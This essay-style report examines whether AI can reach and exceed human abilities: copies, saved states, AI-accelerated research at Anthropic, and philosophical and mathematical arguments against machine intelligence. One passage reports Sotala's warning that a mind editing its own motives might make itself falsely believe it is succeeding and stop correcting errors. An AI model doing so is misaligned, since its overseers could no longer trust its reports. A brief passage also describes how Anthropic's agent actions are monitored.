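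Software can also save its state. After a model has read a long manual, the server can store the intermediate results and start a hundred separate tasks from that point, whereas a hundred employees would each have to read the manual. Sotala describes a similar use for a human mind running on a computer, which could be saved while it is rested and keen, then restored to that state when it gets tired. Language models don't get tired, but a mistake early in a long task can lead to more mistakes later, and going back to a state saved before the mistake removes it.

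Engineers save copies of a model's weights during training so that they can resume after a failure. Over 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, many from faulty chips. After each one, the engineers could repair or replace the hardware and continue from the last saved copy, whereas a person who loses memories in a stroke has no copy to restore them from.

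### Sharing what each copy learns

When companies train a large model, they run many copies at once on different pieces of text. Each copy works out how every weight should change to reduce its own errors. The system then averages these changes and applies the average to all the copies:

change to each weight = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here g₁ is the change the first copy calculated, and so on. If one copy calculates from its text that a weight should rise by 0.4 and another calculates 0.2, both copies raise it by 0.3. When 1,000 copies each read a different book, every copy learns from all 1,000.

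People have to put what they learn into words to share it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that spoken language carries far less information than a person's experience does, so speakers have to compress what they want to say, whereas computers in a data centre can exchange far more. One set of changes to a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, comes to 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second, a person would need about 50,000 years to pass it on.

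This method requires the copies to have practically the same weights, because the same weight may do different jobs in two models that learned separately. Most companies also stop changing a model's weights once customers are using it. When one agent solves a difficult problem, the others then don't benefit unless it leaves notes or the company trains a later version on a record of its work. Genewein and colleagues add that such records are sometimes not enough for learning how to make decisions, a problem similar to that of the kitten in the basket, which could watch but not walk.

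Sotala suggests that digital minds could also share individual skills as separate modules. Engineers now do something close to this. In 2021, Edward Hu and colleagues showed that they could teach a new task to GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, by leaving those weights unchanged and training a set of extra ones about one ten-thousandth the size. Anyone with a copy of the original model can add the extra weights to give it the skill.

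### Editing a mind

Programmers can make software much faster by replacing a slow procedure with a better one. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. He suggests that a digital mind could improve its own algorithms in the same way, remove biases or boredom, or give itself a new sense. With a sense for computer code, it might recognise the same procedure in two programs written in very different ways, much as people see that an object is blue under different kinds of light.

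As Sotala acknowledges, most of this depends on whether digital minds are easy to understand and modify. Language models are easy to modify but hard to understand. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues altered one layer of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The next year, Roi Cohen and colleagues found that such edits often failed to change other facts that should follow from the new one. Nobody can yet edit a model's weights to correct its understanding of a subject the way a programmer corrects a line of code.

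Engineers can improve a model by trial and error. They can copy it, change each copy differently, test them all and delete the ones that got worse. Sotala imagines a digital mind doing this with thousands or millions of copies of itself. Brain surgeons can't experiment so freely because they can't restore a patient from a backup. Sotala also warns that a mind that edits its own motives might make itself wrongly believe it is succeeding, and then no longer want to correct the mistake.

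### Why extra speed is worth more than extra copies

A company with 30 times as much computing power for its AI researchers could run 30 times as many of them, or perhaps make each one think 30 times faster. Both provide the same total amount of thinking. But Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), calculate that the faster researchers would achieve about twice as much. Their model of progress in AI software is roughly

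pace of progress ∝ (speed × number^0.6)^0.5 × (computing power for experiments)^0.5

The exponent of 0.6 applies only to the number of researchers. People who work at the same time sometimes duplicate one another's work or need a result that someone else hasn't finished, so doubling their number yields only 1.5 times as much useful labour. A single researcher who thinks twice as fast still does the steps in order, so no labour is lost to duplication or waiting for others.

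The exponent of 0.5 outside the bracket applies to both, because research also needs experiments. If a laboratory doubles its useful labour but has no more computers to test ideas on, progress becomes only about 1.4 times as fast. With 30 times as many researchers, the pace rises by a factor of

30^(0.6 × 0.5) = 30^0.3 ≈ 2.8

With researchers who think 30 times faster, it rises by

30^0.5 ≈ 5.5

By the same formula, a laboratory would need about 290 times as many researchers to match a 30-fold increase in speed.

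These exponents are partly guesses. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers estimated that having only a tenth of the computing power would slow their progress by 40 per cent. With an exponent of 0.5 for computing power, the model gives 68 per cent. If the researchers are right, that exponent should be about 0.22 and the one for labour about 0.78. Both gains would then be larger, but speed would still help more than copies. More copies would make progress about 5 times as fast, and more speed about 14 times as fast.

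A more serious uncertainty is the formula's assumption that clever thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If each new idea needs a fixed amount of testing, extra researchers of either kind will soon have to wait for the computers.

Copies are usually easier to buy than speed, though, because memory limits how fast a server can produce any single text. Shulman and Bostrom expect the price to rise roughly in proportion to speed at first, then more steeply as speed approaches the limits of the technology. So companies may end up with enormous numbers of copies, even though adding copies helps less than an equal increase in speed would.

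### What Anthropic's agents have achieved

About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the platform that Anthropic's staff use most, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic estimates that in 26 per cent of its AI research and development that month, its model Claude did most of the task from a brief instruction while a person supervised, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude did not work entirely on its own in any area the company measured.

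Large groups of agents seem to do best when they can divide a task and check the result. Genewein and colleagues cite the conversion of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The code had 500,000 lines, and the conversion took less than two weeks. Different agents can translate different files, and the new program can be checked against the old one. Research is harder to check because a new discovery has no earlier version to compare it with.

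A March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, reported by gentic.news, suggests that individual gains can differ greatly from a company's overall progress. The median respondent thought that Claude Mythos Preview, the company's best model at the time, increased their output about fourfold. Yet Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that work about five times as fast would be enough. Davidson and Houlden's formula gives nine times, if half of all progress comes from software and the half that comes from more computing power stays the same.

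By the autumn, the pace of Anthropic's AI progress seems to have roughly doubled. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI but considers that share very uncertain.

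The result surprised some experts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's own range for the true figure is 1.3 to 3. The tests use tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, which makes the conclusion hard for others to check. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's researchers did not all agree.

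By October, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. By Davidson and Houlden's formula, overall progress would be 2.2 times as fast if this is like a 12-fold increase in speed, or 1.6 times as fast if it is like having 12 times as many researchers. METR's figure of 1.9 is between the two. The agreement may be luck, since METR calls the employees' answers very weak evidence. But it shows that a very large gain for each person and a modest one for the company can both be real.

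People's limited attention is one reason for the difference. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. The company's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, too many for anyone to read. Mint reports that one automatic system checks every action before it happens, while another picks out about 100,000 records a week for further automatic review. People see about 50 of the most serious cases. If people had to approve much more of the agents' work, adding agents would mostly lengthen the queue, but more mistakes may get through if people approve less.

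### Mistakes that every copy makes

Identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, so asking more of them may add little. Suppose N copies each estimate a quantity, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the error in their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging 100 estimates reduces the typical error to a tenth of its original size. If the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.5, the error falls only to 71 per cent, and using a million copies would hardly reduce it further.

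Using different models helps less than we might hope. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared many language models on a standard set of questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. A model's weakness can also be more dangerous than a person's, because anyone who learns to exploit one copy can exploit them all.

The same property makes repairs easier. Once engineers correct a mistake in the weights, every copy can have the correction within minutes, whereas a medical school that discovers an error in its teaching has to reach each of its former students. A company can also reduce the correlation between its agents by giving them different instructions or information. Sharing experience tends to increase it again, so agents that tell one another everything may lose some of the benefit of being a group.

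### Waiting and paying

Some results take time to arrive, no matter how many copies of an AI are running. Even AI that designs its own successors could not reveal what a drug does over decades of use or make a stranger an old friend in a weekend, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But Sotala cites John Gustafson's observation that people with more processors usually take on a larger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. Similarly, a laboratory could test 100 drugs instead of one over the same ten years.

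Each copy also costs money to run. In one Anthropic experiment, nine agents worked in parallel and shared their findings. Gentic.news reports that 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. That is cheap for a researcher, but running 30,000 agents all year at that price would cost about $6 billion.

Genewein and colleagues expect this objection to weaken quickly. They estimate that the cost of computation for a fixed task falls by a factor of at least four each year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. But they note that the best models may need more computation as they improve. A company may have to use the newest model to compete, in which case its costs might hardly fall.

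### Whether narrow communication makes people think better

Neil Lawrence, whose argument about the limits of prediction came up earlier, suggests that people may benefit from being unable to share everything they think. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, compares minds by what he calls the embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = computing power / rate of communication

For a person, he divides 10¹⁸ FLOP per second by about 100 bits per second, which gives 10¹⁶. The same ratio for a desktop computer, with 10¹⁰ FLOP per second and 10⁹ bits per second, is 10. He compares the human mind to a racing car with bicycle tyres, which has far more power than it can put on the road and needs great skill to drive.

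Lawrence argues that because people can say so little, each has to build a detailed model of the world and of other minds. He gives an example from the playwright Beau Willimon. A man comes home to find his partner sitting silently on the sofa. He knows her mother has been seriously ill, so he goes to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she bursts into tears because she realises he has understood. They don't need to speak because each can predict so much about the other.

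Genewein and colleagues take seriously the argument that a machine that can transmit everything may never have to summarise, and so may not learn to form the broad concepts that people use. They reply that models trained on human writing seem to acquire many human concepts anyway, but they don't know whether this is enough.

Training also pushes a model to summarise. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 tokens per weight. It can't store the text word for word, so it has to find patterns. But the patterns can be shallow, as with the model that predicted the paths of planets without finding the law of gravity.

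Even if Lawrence is right about why people think as they do, his argument puts machines at a disadvantage only if they have to communicate as much as they can. Engineers could restrict what their agents tell one another and test whether the agents then form better concepts. People can't do the opposite and send a whole memory from one brain to another.

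## Arguments that human abilities cannot be engineered

Cheap copies and saved states are of little use if engineers can't first build human abilities into software. The simplest reason to think they can is that evolution, a process with no foresight, has already produced those abilities. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break this argument into steps:

- Evolution produced human intelligence.
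- If it did, producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution.
- If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
- If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

People exist, so a physical object can have human abilities. The other steps in the argument, about how hard it is to make such an object, are much less certain. Shulman and Bostrom point out that inferring what engineers can do from what evolution did requires separate evidence that engineers are good enough at solving such problems. Engineers have one clear advantage, since they can study a finished brain.

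### Why evolution's success may not have been easy

Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In a large enough universe it would still evolve somewhere, and the species that had it would find that evolution had succeeded on its own planet. It would find the same thing if evolution succeeded on most planets, so it couldn't work out the odds from its own case. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Similarly, someone who interviews only lottery winners can't work out the odds of winning from the fact that everyone she meets has won.

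This objection weakens only the inference that a working design is easy to find. It does not show that human abilities are impossible to engineer, because even if human intelligence arose by a very unlikely accident, its existence proves that matter can think.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the effect. Suppose ten people will exist if a coin lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails. Under the self-sampling assumption, each person should reason as if they were a random member of the group that exists. Heads and tails are then equally likely, because the group contains people like them either way. Under the self-indication assumption, their existence favours the outcome with more people, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads.

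The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because far more observers would exist if it did. In the example of the planets, it could multiply the odds by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little information. Under the self-sampling assumption, the details of evolution on Earth matter much more.

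### What octopuses and the Earth's age add

The selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors evolved everything human intelligence requires, but not that other branches of life did. So if complex learning and tool use required enormous luck, we would expect to find them only in our own branch.

Octopuses are the most useful test because they are so distantly related to us. Our last common ancestor, a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved good memories and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, can solve problems about as well as chimpanzees, according to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025). One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to reach a bucket of food without being trained to.

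In slides on the same subject, Shulman gives three possible explanations. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a simple nervous system. The step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a person may be the hard one. Or the common ancestor may have had an unusually good nervous system that later species could extend. Eyes show how a shared inheritance can mislead us, because they evolved in many separate lineages but all use light-sensitive proteins from the same ancient family.

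The timing of evolution provides further evidence, though some of it points the other way. The physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans appeared late in the period when the Earth can support life. There is no obvious reason why the typical time needed to evolve intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a habitable planet. If it were much shorter, we would probably have appeared earlier. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, which would make intelligence rare.

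But the same timing limits how many lucky steps there can have been. Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than the planet remains habitable. On planets where intelligence does evolve, the hard steps tend to be spread evenly over the available time, however difficult each one is. About four-fifths of the Earth's habitable period had passed when people appeared. If there were n hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish at least this early is about

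0.8ⁿ

This probability is 21 per cent with seven steps and about two in ten billion with 100. The model therefore allows a few hard steps over billions of years but not a long series of them. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step is likely to have happened in the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

This does not rule out one very lucky step between apes and people. But anyone who thinks human abilities cannot be engineered also has to explain why engineers could not take that step deliberately. Perhaps minds do something no computer can do, or finding the right program would take too long.

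### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that minds can do something no computer can. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Both men rely on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931.

Suppose a formal system, a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply, covers ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to write a statement about numbers, G, that is true exactly when the system cannot prove G. If the system proved G, it would have proved a false statement. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot prove G, so G is true.

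Lucas and Penrose reason roughly as follows:

- If a mathematician's mind works like a computer program, some formal system F produces everything she could ever prove.
- If F proves only truths, it cannot prove its own statement G.
- The mathematician can see that G is true.
- Her mind therefore does something that F cannot do, so it does not work like a program.

The weak point is her claim to see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if* F is free of contradictions, and F can prove that much too. To go further, she has to know that the system behind all her own mathematical beliefs is free of contradictions. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas published his argument. Even great logicians have been wrong about whether a system is free of contradictions. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system for arithmetic, and in 1902, while the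 second volume of his book on it was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the system contained a contradiction.

Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their slips and that he is concerned with what they can establish beyond doubt. But he then faces the same difficulty, because he needs to know that this idealised method never leads to a contradiction.

People also cannot consistently assert some statements. In 1962, C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Other people can see that it is true, but nobody would conclude that their minds are more powerful than Lucas's. Similarly, a machine's failure to prove one statement about itself is weak evidence that it lacks human insight.

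Alan Turing had already noticed in 1947 that the theorem places no such limit on machines that sometimes make mistakes. A program that guesses, checks its guesses and is occasionally wrong can assert G as easily as a mathematician can. In 1951 Gödel concluded, more cautiously, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no person could ever solve. He preferred the first possibility, but his theorem leaves both open.

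If Penrose is right, the brain must also use some physical process that a computer cannot reproduce. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process involves quantum effects in microtubules, the tiny tubes that help cells keep their shape. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such effects would last at most 10⁻¹³ seconds, one ten-billionth of the millisecond or so that a neuron takes to fire. Hameroff and others dispute his assumptions. Even if Penrose and Hameroff's theory is correct, engineers might build a device that uses the same physics. Penrose accepts this, since his argument is about computers rather than all machines.

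### A proof that learning human behaviour takes too long

A different argument grants that the mind is a kind of computation and denies that anyone could find the right program in a reasonable time. It comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which the researchers call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, small enough for her computer's memory, that behaves at least slightly like a person:

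Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in that situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random from B is in Bₛ. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

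This is a very low standard. Suppose ten of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, so that a random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², the program has to succeed only 1.01 per cent of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to work every time she uses it. But van Rooij and colleagues claim that no method can reach this standard in a feasible time as situations grow more complex.

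A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. If the size n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps per second 40,000 years. The researchers argue that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a tractable method. Most computer scientists believe none exists.

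Their proof is by contradiction and starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that each pair a string of bits with a yes-or-no answer. She is promised that either a short, fast program gives the right answer every time or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and she has to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

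Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on new ones. The program should beat guessing if a perfect program exists, and cannot if none does. Repeating this a few times would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that is impossible, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the fast learning method cannot exist.

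### What the proof leaves out

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that this proof uses the word "examples" in two senses. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on examples of human behaviour, but in the proof her method receives examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow any pattern that a fast program can generate. A method could learn from people and still fail completely on these examples.

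Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would also rule out things machines can already learn. The mathematics doesn't change if we replace human behaviour with the labels on photographs, so learning to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection, should also be intractable. Neural networks have done this well since 2012. The proof would apply even to learning whether a picture is mostly dark or mostly bright, which is trivial.

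Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can use. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, for example, and people who write English mostly follow its grammar. Repairing the proof would require defining human behaviour mathematically and showing that it is intractable to learn.

One possible repair of this argument relies on people's ability to follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, including a secret code. No learner could predict the coded message without the key, but neither could a person, so this failure hardly counts against a machine. If the examples the machine learns from include the key and the written steps, the task may become easy.

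Van Rooij and colleagues also say that their theorem explains why AI systems can seem human in casual tests and fail in careful ones. Such failures do occur, but they don't confirm the theorem, because a system that is merely unfinished would fail in the same way. Success in today's tests can't refute the theorem either, because the theorem is about how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex.

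Human development is harder for Van Rooij and colleagues to explain. A child acquires adult abilities in about 20 years, with a genome of less than a gigabyte and limited experience, so some feasible process leads from that starting point to human behaviour. They could reply that evolution needed enormous luck to find that starting point, as in Shulman and Bostrom's example of the planets. That is possible, but their proof provides no evidence for it.

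The proof does rule out a fast method that can learn every pattern a fast program can generate, but Guerzhoy notes that this limit was already well known. He also notes that he has not proved the opposite of van Rooij's claim. Nobody has shown mathematically that human behaviour is tractable to learn, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that AGI has not been proved inevitable.

### No free lunch

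A learner that suits human behaviour might do badly on other kinds of data. In 1996, David Wolpert proved a general result of this kind, one of several "no free lunch" theorems. When performance is averaged equally over all possible problems, no learner predicts unseen cases better than any other.

For example, suppose a learner sees three digits, each 0 or 1, and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences of four digits, and for any first three digits, one sequence ends in 0 and another in 1. Any rule for predicting the fourth digit is therefore right for exactly eight of the 16 sequences. Even a sensible rule like "repeat the digit from two places back" does no better than its opposite.

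François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, used the theorem in a 2017 essay to argue against the idea that AI could improve itself into a superintelligence. He wrote that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems. In his view, a human brain is specialised for living as a human, as an octopus's brain is for living as an octopus, and a brain with no specialisation would be good at nothing. He also argued that what people achieve depends heavily on their surroundings and culture, so a better brain alone might achieve little more.

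The theorem doesn't support a limit near the human level, because we don't live in an average of all possible worlds. Nearly all of those worlds are random noise, in which the past is no guide to the future. Suppose instead that only the sequences 0000, 1111, 0101 and 1010 occur. Then the rule "repeat the digit from two places back" is always right, and its opposite is always wrong. Our world also has patterns, and some learners are much better at finding them than others.

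If the theorem did put people at a limit, it would put worms at the same limit, since worms and people do equally well when averaged over every possible world. Yet people can do far more than worms in this world, so we cannot use the theorem to decide whether a machine could do far more than people.

Chollet is right that every learner needs some assumptions about the world. His point about surroundings is also reasonable, but it doesn't depend on the theorem. A machine that needs experiments or human cooperation could be slow to benefit from better reasoning, like the biologist waiting for her cells.

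### The best possible learner

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an attempt to define the best assumptions a learner could make. It is an imaginary agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce. It gives each program that fits its experience so far a weight of

2^(−length of the program in bits)

If a 10-bit program and a 20-bit program both fit what AIXI has observed, the shorter one counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI then uses these weights to calculate the average future reward of every possible plan, and takes the first action of the best one. After seeing the result, it discards the programs that predicted something else and repeats the process. AIXI avoids the no free lunch theorem because its preference for short programs means it doesn't count every possible world equally.

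Ray Solomonoff, who devised this way of weighting programs, proved that it learns remarkably quickly. Suppose that some program generates a sequence of ones and zeros, possibly with some randomness. At each step, the learner's error is the difference between the probability it gives to the next digit and the true probability. If the shortest program that describes the pattern has K bits, the squares of these errors add up, on average, to no more than

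K × ln 2 / 2

This limit holds however long the sequence continues. If K is 1,000, the total is at most about 347, so the learner makes, on average, fewer than 1,400 errors of 50 percentage points or more. Learning therefore does not always require trillions of examples.

Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to determine which programs will eventually produce the right output and which will run forever without producing it. Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can do this in every case. A time limit on each program solves that problem, but there are still too many programs to run, since about 10³⁰¹ are exactly 1,000 bits long. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built a much cruder approximation that learned to play noughts and crosses and a simplified version of Pac-Man.

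Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, call this kind of ideal agent the endpoint of machine intelligence. AIXI also maximises the score that Legg and Hutter use to measure intelligence. People score lower because they forget useful evidence and overlook simple patterns, which AIXI never does.

But we can't infer from AIXI how far above people a machine could go. AIXI cannot exist and may be much better than any agent that can, so the best real machine could be close to people or close to AIXI. Even AIXI cannot predict truly random events or act on information it has never received. Genewein and colleagues similarly warn that superintelligence would not be all-powerful.

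AIXI may not even be the best agent in every useful sense. Its behavior, like Legg and Hutter's score, depends on the choice of programming language. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a perverse choice could make AIXI expect such bad results from trying anything new that it never tried, and so never found out it was wrong. AIXI is also defined as separate from the world, so it can't properly account for the possibility that someone damages the computer it runs on, as a real machine would have to.

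### Birds and aeroplanes

None of these arguments shows that engineers must fail, but the brain might still be too intricate to match in practice. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, compares this worry with what a sceptic in the late 1800s might have said about flying machines. Birds flap, grow new feathers and soar for long distances without moving their wings. Nobody then understood how birds did these things, but engineers soon built aeroplanes that needed very few of these abilities.

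Kokotajlo argues that evolution would make a brain intricate even if a much simpler design with ten times as many neurons could do the same work. As described earlier, larger brains need more energy and make birth harder, and instincts let animals avoid a longer, more dangerous childhood. Evolution already tests millions of individuals, so it can find small improvements without extra trials. Much of the brain's complexity may also serve to make animals want food, safety and offspring, which doesn't necessarily make them more capable.

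We can express this with Bayes' rule. Suppose the brain would have a 99 per cent chance of looking intricate if human-level AI were hard to build, and a 95 per cent chance if it were easy. The strength of the evidence is then

0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04

Someone who thought it 50 per cent likely that AI is hard would move only to 51 per cent. The percentages are invented, but the result will be similar whenever both are high.

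Kokotajlo also guessed that powered flight had to wait until engines produced about as much power for their weight as a bird's muscles do. An assistant collected figures for old engines and found that flight did arrive at about that time. Kokotajlo concludes that engine power determined the decade in which people first flew, though insight and experiment determined who did it first. He suggests that network size and training time may play a similar part in AI, because a larger network makes a working design easier to find.

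Power alone was not enough. In December 1903, Samuel Langley's aeroplane crashed into the Potomac River nine days before the Wright brothers flew, although its engine produced nearly four times as much power for its weight as theirs. According to *brains planes blimps and algorithms*, the Wrights spent a lot of time studying birds and helped develop simple models of lift, which they tested in a wind tunnel. This is compatible with Kokotajlo's account, but it suggests that engineers may need to understand some of the brain's principles even if they can ignore most of its details.

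The best objection to the comparison is that flying is the only thing a bird does that an aeroplane has to do. Aeroplanes can't land on a twig, find their own food or heal a broken wing. AGI, by definition, has to match people across most cognitive tasks, so it may need to share many more features with the brain than an aeroplane shares with a bird.

Kokotajlo accepts that an objection of this kind could succeed if it identified a feature that AI needs and engineers are unlikely to reproduce soon. He thinks sample efficiency is a good candidate. A machine that learns slowly might make many expensive mistakes while learning to run a company, and its skills could be out of date by the time it acquired them. He is not convinced, because he suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines would need a bird's energy efficiency or its control in the air.

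Kokotajlo calls the history of flight only weak evidence about AI, and other inventions have gone differently. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release enormous amounts of energy, but engineers have worked on fusion power since the 1950s and still have no commercial power station. Flight may also be an easier problem than intelligence, since it evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence has appeared only once. But Shulman and Bostrom suggest not reading too much into that, because the first species to become so intelligent may prevent others from following it.

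## How AI has acquired abilities it lacked

Poor sample efficiency is the latest of many shortcomings that critics have thought would hold machines back. Some earlier ones were stated with a test, so we can check whether machines later passed it, how long they took and whether engineers had to copy the brain.

| Missing ability | Early result | Later result | Time | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
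| Champion-level chess | 1965: programs lose to amateurs | 1997: Deep Blue beats the world champion | 32 years | Search |
| Naming objects in photographs | 1966: a summer project at MIT fails | 2015: 3.6% error, against 5.1% for a practised person | 49 years | Brain-inspired network, backpropagation, scale |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 2012: test published; best score still 64% in 2018 | 2019: 90% | 7 years | Scale |
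| Competition mathematics | 2021: 7% | 2024: 95% | 3 years | Scale, then reinforcement learning |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 2020: 0% | 2026: 98.5% | 6 years | Scale, reinforcement learning |
| Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3) | March 2026: below 1% | September 2026: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up | 6 months | Scale, reinforcement learning, better memory |

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who pointed out AI's failure at chess in 1965, thought that good players focus on promising moves without checking the alternatives one by one. He may have been right about people, but IBM's Deep Blue won without that skill, by examining about 200 million positions per second.

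The pronoun test, by Hector Levesque and colleagues, uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Changing "big" to "small" changes what "it" refers to, so they expected a machine would need common sense to pass. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90 per cent on the test in 2019 with a language model. They also wrote a larger set of similar sentences and removed those with accidental clues to the answer. The best model scored 79 per cent on that set, and people scored 94 per cent.

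The table is a biased sample because it includes only gaps that have been closed. The falling times are also hard to interpret, because companies now spend far more on closing gaps and machines could already do much more when the later tests began.

### Ideas from the brain and ideas from elsewhere

Convolutional networks, which made the breakthrough in recognising photographs, are the clearest example of AI drawing on neuroscience. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular angle in a particular place. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a network modelled on these findings. A convolutional network applies the same small detector everywhere in a picture. A detector 5 pixels wide and 5 high needs 25 weights, whereas connecting every pixel of a 100 × 100 picture to 10,000 units needs 100 million. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky,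 Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used such a network to cut the error rate in the ImageNet contest to 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best entry.

Learning from predictions of reward has a more tangled history. The learner adjusts its expectations by the error

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, V is the total reward it expects from a situation, and γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. If the learner expected 5 points, received 1 and now expects 6 more, with γ at 0.9, the error δ is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4, and it raises its estimate for the earlier situation. Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this method in the 1980s from psychologists' theories of how animals learn. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague borrowed it from engineering to show that dopamine-releasing cells in monkeys' brains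 fire roughly in line with δ.

Long-Ji Lin proposed in 1992 that a program should store its experiences and train on them repeatedly, a method called experience replay. Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that brain cells active together while a rat explored were active together again when it slept. DeepMind used replay in the Atari-playing program it published in 2015. The program averaged 317 points at Breakout with replay and 10 without it.

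Backpropagation, which trains nearly all modern networks, has no established counterpart in the brain. It starts from the error in the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error. This requires the strength of every forward connection on the way back, but a synapse carries signals in only one direction. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found in 2016 that a small network can learn even if the backward connections have fixed random strengths, so the brain might use an approximation of backpropagation. But in 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that such methods did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet.

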